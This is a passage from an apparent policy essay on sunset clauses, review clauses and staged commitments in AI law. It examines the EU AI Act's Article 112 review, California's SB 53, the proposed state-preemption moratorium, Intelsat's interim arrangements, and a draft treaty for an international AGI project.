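A narrower version of Kysar's argument still holds, because campaigns have fixed costs. If each one costs 3 in lawyers and staff time whatever the prize, the industry spends 15 over the decade instead of 3. Its opponents bear the same costs but usually have less money, so a small civil liberties group can afford a campaign every two years much less easily than a large AI developer can. But a group that lost the first time gets another hearing, and by then it may have evidence of harm that did not exist before.

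Civil liberties groups have used every end date for the Section 702 surveillance power to press for a warrant requirement, and they came within a vote of winning one in the House. They would have had far fewer chances if the power had been permanent. In the chemical case, the regulated companies lobbied to renew their own regulation and failed. Neither outcome looks like a rich industry buying a law. The cyber-sharing law is closer to what Kysar feared, with trade associations repeatedly writing letters to get a few more months of the same text.

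She also seems right about information, at least in general, since an end date does not produce evidence by itself. The Section 702 debates drew on published counts of searches and court findings of misuse, and Texas employs staff to write the reports. The short extensions of the cyber law had no comparable source of evidence.

### End dates in AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, an early test, took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It required some businesses to disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI, and set up a state office that could grant companies temporary relief from rules while they tried out new products. In the 2025 session the legislature moved the repeal date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty to apply mainly to high-risk uses and to customers who clearly asked.

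So the legislature did revisit and change the law in its first regular session after the Act took effect. But when that session ended in March 2025, the Act had been in force for about ten months. That was long enough for legislators to hear which parts businesses found awkward, but hardly long enough to learn whether disclosure protected anybody. A short first term may be better for correcting drafting mistakes than for testing whether a policy works, and the longer second term gives more time for that test.

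The most prominent federal AI proposal with an end date was a ban on state regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Supporters then cut the term to five years, called it a "temporary pause", added exceptions and made it a condition of federal broadband money. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. That November, congressional Republicans tried to add a new version to the annual defence bill, but the bill passed without it.

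Shortening a term is a common way to win over doubters, and some evidence suggests it can help. In 2015 the economists Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. Bills with sunset clauses may differ from others in ways that also affect their chances, so they used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of the clause. They concluded that a clause made a bill more likely to pass. However, they looked at only one Congress, and the moratorium shows that the effect has limits.

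Halving the term did not resolve the main objections. The pause would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, and the Institute argues that nobody can sensibly divide authority over a new technology ten years ahead. It compares the attempt to deciding in the first years of electric power which level of government should license electricians. Congress, the states and the courts worked out the eventual division of authority over decades, in response to one another.

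As with other sunset clauses, the pause would have ended without a vote and the states would have recovered their powers, so a deadlocked Congress could not have extended the ban by accident. But companies would have had five years to build products and business models without state rules, and any state that then wanted to regulate would have faced an industry with far more to lose. Opponents also had good reason to suspect that supporters would ask for an extension.

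Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would use end dates more narrowly. Companies could apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct an AI product, renewable for up to ten years in total. Each renewal would concern one company and one set of rules, and officials would have some experience with the waiver to examine. If they did nothing, the waiver would end and the ordinary rules would apply again, so a company that wanted to keep its waiver would have a strong incentive to produce evidence for renewal.

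## Do mandatory reviews change anything when no law expires?

A sunset clause gets legislators' attention because the law will end if they do nothing. A mandatory review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a certain date or after a certain event, but the law stays in force whatever they conclude, and even if they never do the review.

In the earlier illustration, a rule with a sunset clause was worth 60 + 20r − 40l, where r is the chance of proper reconsideration and l the chance of an unwanted lapse. A rule with a review clause cannot lapse by accident, so it is worth 60 + 20r, less the cost of the review. If r were the same for both, the review clause would always be better. A sunset clause is better only if it raises r by more than twice the chance of an unwanted lapse. If that chance is one in ten, the sunset clause has to raise r by more than 20 percentage points.

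But r may be very low, because someone must carry out the review, they must have useful evidence, and a person with the power to change the law must take up the result. If each of these has a 60% chance, r is about 22% and the clause adds only about 4 to the value of the rule.

### What a review clause contains

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024 and has one of the more detailed review clauses in AI policy. Article 5 bans a few practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, for which developers will have to meet stricter requirements.

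The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the review clause, gives the timetable for revisiting all this. The Commission, the EU's executive, must assess every year whether either list needs amending. By 2 August 2028 it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether the supervision system works. By 2 August 2029 it must report on the regulation as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. Both reports recur every four years. The duty to review depends only on dates, so a serious accident would not oblige the Commission to start early, though it could choose to.

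The Commission proposed the AI Act and, through its AI Office, enforces parts of it, so it largely reviews its own work. National authorities must give the Commission information on request. The Commission must take into account the views of the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and a board of national officials. It sends its yearly findings to the Parliament and the Council.

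After that, the Commission must propose amendments only "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has to debate the findings or vote on them.

Article 112 also has no penalty for a late review. The EU treaties let member states and other EU institutions sue the Commission for failing to act, though private citizens rarely can. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It won in December 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. That case concerned a duty to adopt a specific legal act, which is easier to enforce than a duty to assess something.

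The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 112, which requires the reviews, but it postpones the rules that the reviews are meant to examine. The requirements for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

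When the Commission reports in August 2028, it will have eight months of experience with the Annex III requirements instead of two years, and none with the product rules. The yearly assessments for 2025, 2026 and 2027 are due before any of the high-risk requirements apply.

### The EU's first yearly review

The first yearly assessment was due in August 2025. That June, *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed it because rules on general-purpose AI were more urgent. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a new target of April. The review appeared on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late, as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026).

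The delay left the report with out-of-date evidence. Commission officials had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July. They also reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had collected, largely from press reports. The incidents dated from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, so the newest was almost a year old when the report came out.

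Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The officials looked closely at about 30%, or some 1,100. They would recommend a new ban only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights and no existing EU law dealt with it adequately. They would recommend adding a use to the high-risk list only if it was at least as risky as those already on it.

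One gap passed the test for a ban. Article 5 did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people were not enough, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

By then the EU had agreed to fill the gap. In January 2026 Spain proposed a ban after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made nude images of women and minors. The proposal had enough support by mid-March, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), and negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, thirteen days before the review appeared. They added it to a package of amendments the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to postpone and simplify the Act. The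 new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The review may have had some influence before it was published. Bertuzzi reported on 11 March that the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. That removed an argument against adding a ban on them. But Lagodinsky's colleagues and several governments were already pushing for the ban, and they probably would not have dropped it without the letter.

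For almost everything else, the answer was that it was too early to tell. Most of the governments consulted saw no need to amend the lists, saying they had no experience of enforcing them. The Commission marked several uses for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, AI for debt collection, emotion recognition in migration control and systems that help with scams. Its summary of public opinion slightly overstates satisfaction with the existing lists because it counted people who skipped the relevant question as satisfied. Of 547 respondents, slightly more than 10% proposed new bans and around 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list.

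Waiting for enforcement experience is reasonable if the harm is slow and reversible. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that waiting can also be self-defeating. Closing borders works best early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and the case for it weakens as they learn more. Therapy chatbots could follow the same pattern. By the time several national authorities have handled enough complaints to compare them, millions of people may rely on the products, which would make it harder to argue for treating them as high-risk.

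### California's yearly reassessment

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents and requires the largest of these developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have since enacted comparable laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

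Even a transparency law has to define whom it covers, and that definition can quickly go out of date. Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both numbers are proxies. Dickinson and Frazier expect computing thresholds to cover more models than the drafters intended, and this one will also miss dangerous models if developers find ways to build them with less computing power.

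By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider federal and international thresholds, hear from academics, companies and open-source developers, and prefer definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. This task is narrower than the Commission's, and a small team could do it in a few months.

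Under SB 53 the department can only recommend a change, and a legislator must then turn the recommendation into a bill. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold itself from 2027. The January date helps, since Californian legislators introduce most of the year's bills by late February. But an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so the definition will lag a year behind the assessment even if everyone moves promptly. An urgent bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote.

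Here, the department could deliver a good report on time every January and the legislature could still ignore it for a decade. The EU case does not show this kind of failure.

### How often reviews happen

It is hard to give one on-time rate for EU reviews because many review clauses are too vague for anyone to tell whether the Commission has complied. The European Parliament's research service publishes a running checklist of laws coming due for review, *Review Clauses in EU Legislation*, but the European Court of Auditors found in 2018 that many clauses did not make clear what kind of review legislators wanted, or when. The Court recommended that the EU institutions agree on common drafting guidance.

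The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, set clear dates for the Commission to report on it, and the Commission missed them only slightly. The report due by 25 May 2020 came out on 24 June, and the one due in May 2024 came out that July. Neither report came with a proposal to amend the law. The Commission proposed amendments in 2025 as part of packages meant to simplify rules for business, much as it did with the AI Act.

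In the United Kingdom, a 2015 Act normally requires ministers to include a review clause in regulations that affect business. The first report is due within five years and must consider whether a lighter rule could achieve the same aim. Departments have missed many of these reviews, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that checks the quality of the reviews, has repeatedly complained about this. A civil servant who skips a review risks very little, because the regulation stays in force anyway.

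The American record is longer. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, passed in 1980, requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities. Agencies must announce every year which rules they will review. In the 1990s the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies thought the requirement covered only rules that had a significant impact when issued, while others looked at the impact at the time of review. An agency that took the first view could leave most of its rules off the list.

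In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the GAO compared reviews required by statute with reviews agencies chose to do. The mandatory reviews mostly ended with no change, while the voluntary ones led to action more often. This is partly because officials volunteer to review rules they already suspect are faulty. Still, the difference suggests that requiring officials to review a rule does little to make them want to change it.

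The US Department of Health and Human Services tried to give section 610 more force after finding that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, it issued a sunset rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them on schedule. Critics objected that the department could not review thousands of regulations in time, and that patients would lose protections by accident. The Biden administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before any regulation had expired.

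Canada's private-sector privacy law, which took effect in 2001, shows that legislators miss reviews too. A parliamentary committee is supposed to review the law every five years, so four reviews were due by 2021. Committees carried out two, in 2006–07 and 2017–18. The first committee recommended that companies be required to report data breaches. Parliament enacted that requirement in 2015, and it took effect in 2018, eleven years after the recommendation. The second committee called for a general overhaul in 2018, which is still before Parliament as Bill C-36.

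### Embryo research in Australia and Canada

In December 2002 the Australian Parliament banned human cloning and required a licence for research on human embryos. Because members disagreed deeply, they also required an independent committee to start reviewing the laws after two years and report before the laws were three years old. The cloning ban had no end date, but a restriction on using embryos created after April 2002 expired automatically in 2005.

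Ministers appointed a committee of six people from law, medicine, science and ethics, chaired by John Lockhart, a retired federal judge. It received more than a thousand written submissions and held meetings around the country. It reported on 19 December 2005, the last possible day, with 54 recommendations. The most contentious was to let licensed scientists create cloned embryos for research and grow them for up to 14 days, while keeping the ban on cloning to produce a baby.

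The cabinet decided in mid-2006 to leave the law as it was. In most parliamentary systems that would have ended the matter, because the cabinet largely controls the agenda. But some government members objected, and Prime Minister John Howard agreed to a free vote, in which members need not follow their party. Kay Patterson, a senator and former health minister, introduced a bill based on the report. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32 in November and the lower house by 82 to 62 in December.

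Lockhart's committee could not force a vote, but it gave Patterson a detailed proposal from a body her own government had appointed, at a time when members of parliament knew the review was due. The Senate margin was two votes, so this probably mattered. Scientists and patient groups might still have got the change a few years later without the review.

The 2006 amendments required another review. A committee chaired by Peter Heerey, another former judge, reported in 2011 and recommended keeping the framework largely as it was, and Parliament did so. The review may still have been a good one, so counting amendments is a poor way to judge a review clause.

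Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 required a parliamentary committee to review how the Act was working within three years of the creation of a new federal agency. The agency was created in 2006, but the review appears never to have taken place. The Supreme Court struck down much of the Act in December 2010, and the government later closed the agency. Australia's law had required ministers to appoint a reviewer by a set date, whereas in Canada Parliament first had to choose one of its own committees to do the review. No individual was at fault if it didn't.

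### Air quality and the right to sue

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years and revise them "as may be appropriate". Agency scientists summarise the new research. A committee of independent scientists then comments in public and recommends whether to change the limit. The administrator, who heads the agency, must make a formal decision and explain any departure from the committee's advice.

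So the review ends in a decision, even if it is to change nothing, and anyone affected can challenge that decision in court. Citizens can also sue if the agency misses the deadline. In such a case, a judge can tell the administrator when to decide but not what limit to set.

The agency still misses its deadlines. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it for thirty years, although at least five reviews were due in that time. In 2004 an environmental group and residents of a Missouri town with a lead smelter sued, and a court ordered the agency to finish its review by 2008. The new limit was a tenth of the old one. By then scientists had known for years that lead harms children at levels once thought safe.

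The agency has reviewed its limits on fine particles, or soot, more often. It set its first limit for the smallest particles in 1997, after a lawsuit by the American Lung Association led a judge to order a decision. It tightened one of its two limits in 2006 and the other in 2012, decided in 2020 to change neither, and reconsidered and tightened the annual limit in 2024. The annual limit fell from 15 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre over those 27 years. In late 2025 the agency, under a new administration, asked a court to strike down the 2024 change.

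Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use the air limits as an example in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010). They reserve the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that both revise their rules when knowledge improves and take steps to produce that knowledge. After the 1997 decision on soot, for instance, Congress paid for a large research programme, an outside scientific committee set its priorities, and later reviews used the results. McCray, Oye and Petersen found only a handful of programmes that did both when they looked across American environmental, health and safety regulation.

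The AI Act does less to produce evidence. The Commission relied on a database of press reports because no official one existed yet. The evidence should improve once companies have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that duty depends on requirements the EU has just postponed.

### Which reviews led to change

| Review | Who reviews | How it ends | Who can act if it is late | Result so far |
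|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, yearly | The Commission | Report to Parliament and Council | EU institutions and member states, in theory | Nine months late; confirmed a gap already being closed |
| California's SB 53, yearly | A state department | Recommendations to the legislature | Mainly the legislature | First due 1 January 2027 |
| US section 610 | The agency that made the rule | Keep, amend or withdraw the rule | Small businesses, who seldom sue | Patchy compliance, few changes |
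| Canadian privacy law | A parliamentary committee | Report to Parliament | Nobody | Two reviews of four; slow change |
| Australian embryo laws, 2005 | An independent committee | Report to governments and Parliament | Parliament | On time; law changed in a year |
| US air quality limits | The EPA, with outside scientists | A formal decision | Any citizen, in court | Often late; limits much stricter |

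Six cases cannot prove much, and the Australian and air quality reviews are well known partly because they led to change. But they also differ from the others in what happened after the reviewers finished. At the EPA, the administrator must sign and defend a decision. In Canberra, a senator had a bill she could introduce and colleagues who were free to vote for it. The Commission's report ends with a list of things to watch, and nobody outside the Commission can make it act on them.

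Who does the review matters too, though less than one might expect. The EPA reviews its own limits and has repeatedly tightened them, because the outside scientists' advice is public and the administrator has to answer it. The Commission could do something similar with little effort by asking an independent panel to comment on each yearly draft and publishing a reply to each recommendation. An amendment to Article 112 could go further by requiring the Parliament's responsible committee to hold a hearing on the report within, say, three months.

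A right to sue is a stronger remedy, but it has drawbacks. Lawsuits set the agency's priorities, so pollutants that well-funded groups campaign against get attention first. Agencies also tend to focus on finishing reviews, because a judge can measure that. An agency that rushed an AI review to meet a court deadline could settle a question on thin evidence. Even so, the lead limit would probably have stayed the same for longer without the suit, and an AI Act review will often come last if officials can postpone it whenever something more urgent comes up.

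### Should governance documents say when they go stale?

All of these reviews start on a set date, but technology does not change on a five-year or even a yearly schedule. Some recent work proposes that documents governing AI should also state the conditions under which their authors would no longer stand by them.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, takes the idea from aviation. Engineers who certify aircraft software use tools to check their work, and the tools themselves need approval. If nothing changes, the approval stands. To keep using a tool after moving it to a new computing environment, the engineers must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. To keep using it after changing the tool itself, they must work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest.

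Zietsman wants AI governance documents to declare an "epoch limit" of the same kind, naming an event or date that ends the document's validity and a person responsible for checking it again. He adds a third sort of limit for assumptions, which he admits is less developed. His example is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers can prove that its software matches its specification, but the specification assumes perfect sensors and cooperative aircraft. If those assumptions fail, the proof loses most of its value, even though nobody has changed the software.

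Zietsman's evidence is narrow. He scored 34 documents and found that none stated a condition that would make it out of date. But most were instruction files for AI agents, not laws or company safety policies. The raters were AI models, and he acknowledges that he designed the scoring system himself. He also makes the broader claim that no current AI governance instrument meets the standard, but whether that is true depends on how strictly one reads the standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close, because companies that sign its safety chapter must reassess their safety frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate.

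It would be a mistake to let laws lapse by default, as aviation does with approvals for checking tools. Engineers can still check the work by hand when a tool loses its approval, but there may be no fallback when a law lapses, as happened with the American chemical plant programme in 2023. It would be safer for a stale condition to trigger a review with a deadline while the law remains in force.

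SB 53 would be a good place to try this. Its computing threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are less dangerous than those trained with more. The legislature could state that assumption in the statute and require the department to reassess it within 90 days if a model below the threshold matches the leading models on specified dangerous-capability tests. Without that requirement, if such a model appeared in February, the department could wait until the following January to reassess.

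Kolt and colleagues note that the main AI governance frameworks do not specify what information would lead to a change, and that it is unclear what the EU would need to learn to alter its high-risk list. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since drafters cannot foresee every contingency and open-ended standards leave regulators room to respond. The Commission's 2026 report has since explained its criteria in more detail, but applying them still requires judgement.

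Their objection is a good one against a closed list of conditions. If drafters name five events and a sixth one happens, officials may say they have no duty to act. The objection is weaker against a list that supplements a regular review, because the yearly review still covers whatever the drafters missed. The remaining difficulty is choosing conditions that are specific but hard to game. Companies can tune a model to a named test, and a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be useless next year.

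Someone also has to notice when a condition has been met. Developers often keep secret how much computing power went into a model, so the department might not know that a model was below the line. The air quality limits are easier to check because monitors measure pollution and the results are public. If outsiders can check a condition, such as a count of reported incidents in a category the law does not cover, they have grounds to demand a review before officials would choose to start one.

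## Can commitments be made in stages so that each one forces the next decision?

A staged commitment leaves part of the bargain to be settled later, unlike sunset and review clauses, which apply to rules that are already complete. Governments used one in the 1960s to build the first worldwide satellite telephone network, and they settled the rest of the bargain three years late. AI companies have made staged promises about safety since 2023, but their record is much weaker.

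### Intelsat's interim terms

By the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, but the Kennedy administration wanted one that would also reach poorer countries, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the consortium that became Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) attributes the speed of this agreement partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to the founders' decision to leave the permanent terms for later.

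The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required a committee of the members to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion" and consider whether to keep the interim structure permanently or create an international organisation with its own staff. Within three months of the report, the US government had to call a conference, and the members would aim to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. The permanent terms, whatever their form, had to protect existing investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, and let every party contribute to general policy.

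The agreement also had a spending trigger. The founders expected to spend $200 million, and if the total looked likely to pass $300 million, the members had to hold a special conference before the committee could decide on the extra contributions.

If the talks failed, the interim agreement would stay in force, so nobody would lose telephone service. But this default suited the US much better than anyone else because of the voting rules.

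### What the US held and what it gave up

Votes followed each country's expected use of the system, which favoured the US as the largest user of international telephony. MacAskill and Hadshar put the US's opening share at 60.1%, but it was probably nearer 61%. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the total, which would have shrunk every other share in proportion. A share of 60.1% would then have fallen to 49.9%, below the 50.5% floor that MacAskill and Hadshar also report.

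The US could win any ordinary vote alone, but fourteen subjects, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, needed the US vote plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the US needed the support of at least one European member. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the US vote plus 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

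The Americans hoped to keep most of this. Their opening proposal, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (United States Delegation, 1967), called the consortium a success and recommended modest changes. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), changed a good deal more.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | US proposal, 1967 | Permanent terms, in force 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vote | US about 61%, never below 50.5% | No member above 50% | No member above 40% |
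| Important decisions | US plus 12.5%, or 8.5% after 60 days on some matters | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | A single manager, as before | Comsat for about six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate satellite systems | One global system only | Domestic satellites allowed | Regional systems allowed after consultation |
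| Meeting of all members | None | Yearly, with votes partly weighted by investment | Usually every two years, one vote per state |

The American veto ended because a measure could also pass with the support of all governors but three. On a board of 23, twenty governors could pass a measure whatever their share of the votes, so the US needed three allies to block one. The 40% cap alone would have left the veto in place, because when a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, a member with 40% can block it.

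In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, described the other concessions. The US had wanted a single global system, but it accepted that Europe could launch regional satellites after submitting the plans to Intelsat, whose findings would be recommendations without sanctions. Small countries gained too. The US first suggested a minimum investment share of 0.025%, then doubled this in a later government paper after small members pressed for more than token membership. The permanent terms also let groups of at least five small members from the same region share a seat on the board.

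### Why the others joined, and why the US gave way

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s, but they lacked the technology. By joining Intelsat, they got free access to its inventions and technical data, the right to run their own ground stations, and a share of contracts where their firms matched rivals on price and quality. They also got the promise of a second negotiation after an interim period. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink by then, which would strengthen the Europeans' position, so the US negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

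The US wanted early control more than lasting control. The type of satellite had to be chosen almost at once, and AT&T preferred a system in lower orbits, whose expensive ground stations would have deterred poorer countries. Through Intelsat, the US got satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Those satellites were already in orbit by the time the members negotiated permanent terms, so the choice of satellite type was already settled.

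A later U.S. Senate report says instead that the consortium was formed because companies were unwilling to take on the financial risk alone. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that when Comsat raised $200 million, investors wanted more shares than were on sale, and that Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. Their explanation, that the US wanted a quick success in the space race and goodwill in developing countries, fits these facts better.

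It is less obvious why the US gave up so much in 1971, since the interim terms would have continued without a deal. According to a note in the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the permanent agreement needed the support of two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the shares. The US held more than half of the shares, so it could have blocked the agreement indefinitely.

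Washburn told Seavey that Comsat's managers thought change was inevitable. Intelsat had grown from eleven countries to 69 by the time the talks opened, and to 79 by the time they ended, and few of the newcomers wanted to belong to an American-run body. American use of the system was also growing more slowly than everyone else's, so the US share would have fallen anyway. The US therefore sacrificed fairly little by giving up votes it was going to lose. It also kept some influence outside the treaty, because Europe needed American rockets to launch regional satellites. A U.S. State Department document from the period shows that officials planned to limit the launches they offered according to their own reading of the article on regional systems.

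### What the 1969 deadline achieved

The agreement had named a committee to write the report and a government to call the conference. The committee reported in December 1968, just in time, and the conference opened on 24 February 1969, within the three months allowed.

Reaching agreement took 27 months. The first head of the American delegation had expected to finish in one meeting, and President Nixon had expected a deal by the end of 1969. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a compromise package, and delegates settled the remaining points in May 1971. The permanent terms took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target.

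The founders' interim agreement did not specify when permanent terms would count as being in force or what would happen to members who chose not to continue, according to a COMSAT (1969) draft dated the day before the conference opened. The delegates therefore had to negotiate the transition as well as the permanent terms.

The date reliably started the talks but did little to finish them. The delay was tolerable because the satellites kept working, and the US, which benefited from it, had other reasons to settle. A staged agreement in which the leading party has no such reasons could remain interim for decades.

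### Laws that are temporary from the start

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed in August 2025 that every major new law or institution created as AI advances should include a reauthorisation clause, similar to a sunset clause. He worries about lock-in, because advanced AI could make a mistake in the first version very hard to undo. He applies the idea to the governance of any national or international project to build AGI.

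A law's term could be a number of years, such as 20, or it could depend on how much computing has taken place. For example, a law could last for ten years' worth of computing at the rate when it passed. If that rate doubled every year, the law would expire after about three years. A calendar date would be harder to dispute than a global total of computing, which nobody measures precisely.

MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson took the number from French mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, he thought, the survivors and new adults should not be bound by the choices of the dead.

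Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea would work badly in practice. If a replacement did not pass in time, every right that depended on the old law would vanish. He expected violent struggles over property as each expiry date approached, and he thought people would be less willing to invest or lend. He added that earlier generations leave benefits as well as burdens, since a generation may borrow to pay for something that mostly helps its successors. He also thought that people who could repeal a law but did not had agreed to it.

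That last argument is weaker if people can't repeal the law, which is the case that concerns MacAskill. Madison's worry about gaps still applies, and the lapse of the American chemical plant programme is a small modern example. Some rules, including certain bans, may also be better without an end date.

MacAskill gives Intelsat as his successful example of a temporary commitment, but it worked differently from the clause he proposes. A reauthorisation clause ends the institution if nobody acts, whereas Intelsat's members only had a duty to negotiate, and the old terms continued until they agreed on new ones. An institution that runs dangerous AI systems probably needs Intelsat's arrangement. If the institution expired, there might be no agreed owner for the models and no rules for the people guarding them. But under this arrangement, whoever benefits from the old terms can drag out the talks.

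### A draft treaty for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the Intelsat approach in a draft treaty. A group of democracies would jointly fund the development of AGI, contract the work to one or more companies, and forbid training the most advanced models elsewhere without permission. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The author calls the proposal tentative and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not plan to pursue the work further.

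The draft describes all of this as interim. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came sooner. AGI here means systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached it. The fixed 2045 date is sensible because the committee might never agree that AGI had arrived.

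The draft leaves out much of what made the 1964 clause work. It requires no report or conference, sets no principles to limit the definitive terms, and specifies no default outcome if the members miss the date.

The voting rules could also let the US rewrite the treaty alone. The US would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and countries that follow the rules 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy equity but not vote, and major decisions, including treaty amendments, need two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting equity counted, the US would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The same is true before any of the 23% is sold. The proposal's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

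Timing may be the most serious weakness. In 1964 the members put off permanent terms until the Europeans would be stronger. But five years after AGI, the project and its largest shareholder may be far stronger than at the start, leaving the other members little to bargain with. Forethought itself argues that whoever controls superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could decide what happens next for the whole world. If that is right, the most important decisions would be made during the interim period, as the choice of satellite was.

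Forethought does try to preserve the smaller members' leverage. Half of the computing would be outside the US, leaders of every founding country could use kill switches on the data centres, and the models would be encrypted so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. These measures matter more to the second negotiation than any date because, if they worked, the US would still need its partners when the talks began. It would be simpler, though, to require definitive terms before the project trained a system that passed a stated test of ability, so that the smaller members could bargain before AGI existed.

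### How far satellites resemble AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar say that Intelsat would be a useful model for an international AGI project, though they aren't arguing for having one. They see several differences between AGI and satellites. The gains from AGI could be vastly larger, which might make countries more willing to accept a small share on American terms. AGI's military uses also matter more. Armed forces in the 1960s kept classified work off the commercial system by building separate satellites, but a general-purpose AI can't be split so easily. American export rules obstructed Intelsat's access to military satellite technology, and would probably cause more trouble in an AI project.

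Governments also had decades of experience with telephone networks before Intelsat, and they launched all the rockets. Private companies, however, do most of the leading work on AI, so a treaty between governments would bind the main developers only indirectly. An official who wanted to run the project would have to hire people who know how to do it.

The US depends more on its allies now than it did in 1964, since Dutch and Taiwanese firms provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can yet replace. MacAskill and Hadshar note that allies could therefore win better terms, but would also have more reason to hold out for them, which could slow negotiations. The 1964 talks were quick partly because the Europeans were in a weak position.

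Intelsat's timetable also looks slow for AI. Its permanent terms took effect eight and a half years after the interim agreement was signed. At that pace, an interim AGI treaty signed in 2027 would reach its permanent form in 2035. Intelsat is most useful as a guide to the first stage, where it shows that a dominant country may accept limits on its power in return for speed and partners. It is less useful for the second stage, because the US gave up control when it expected to lose ground anyway.

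### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

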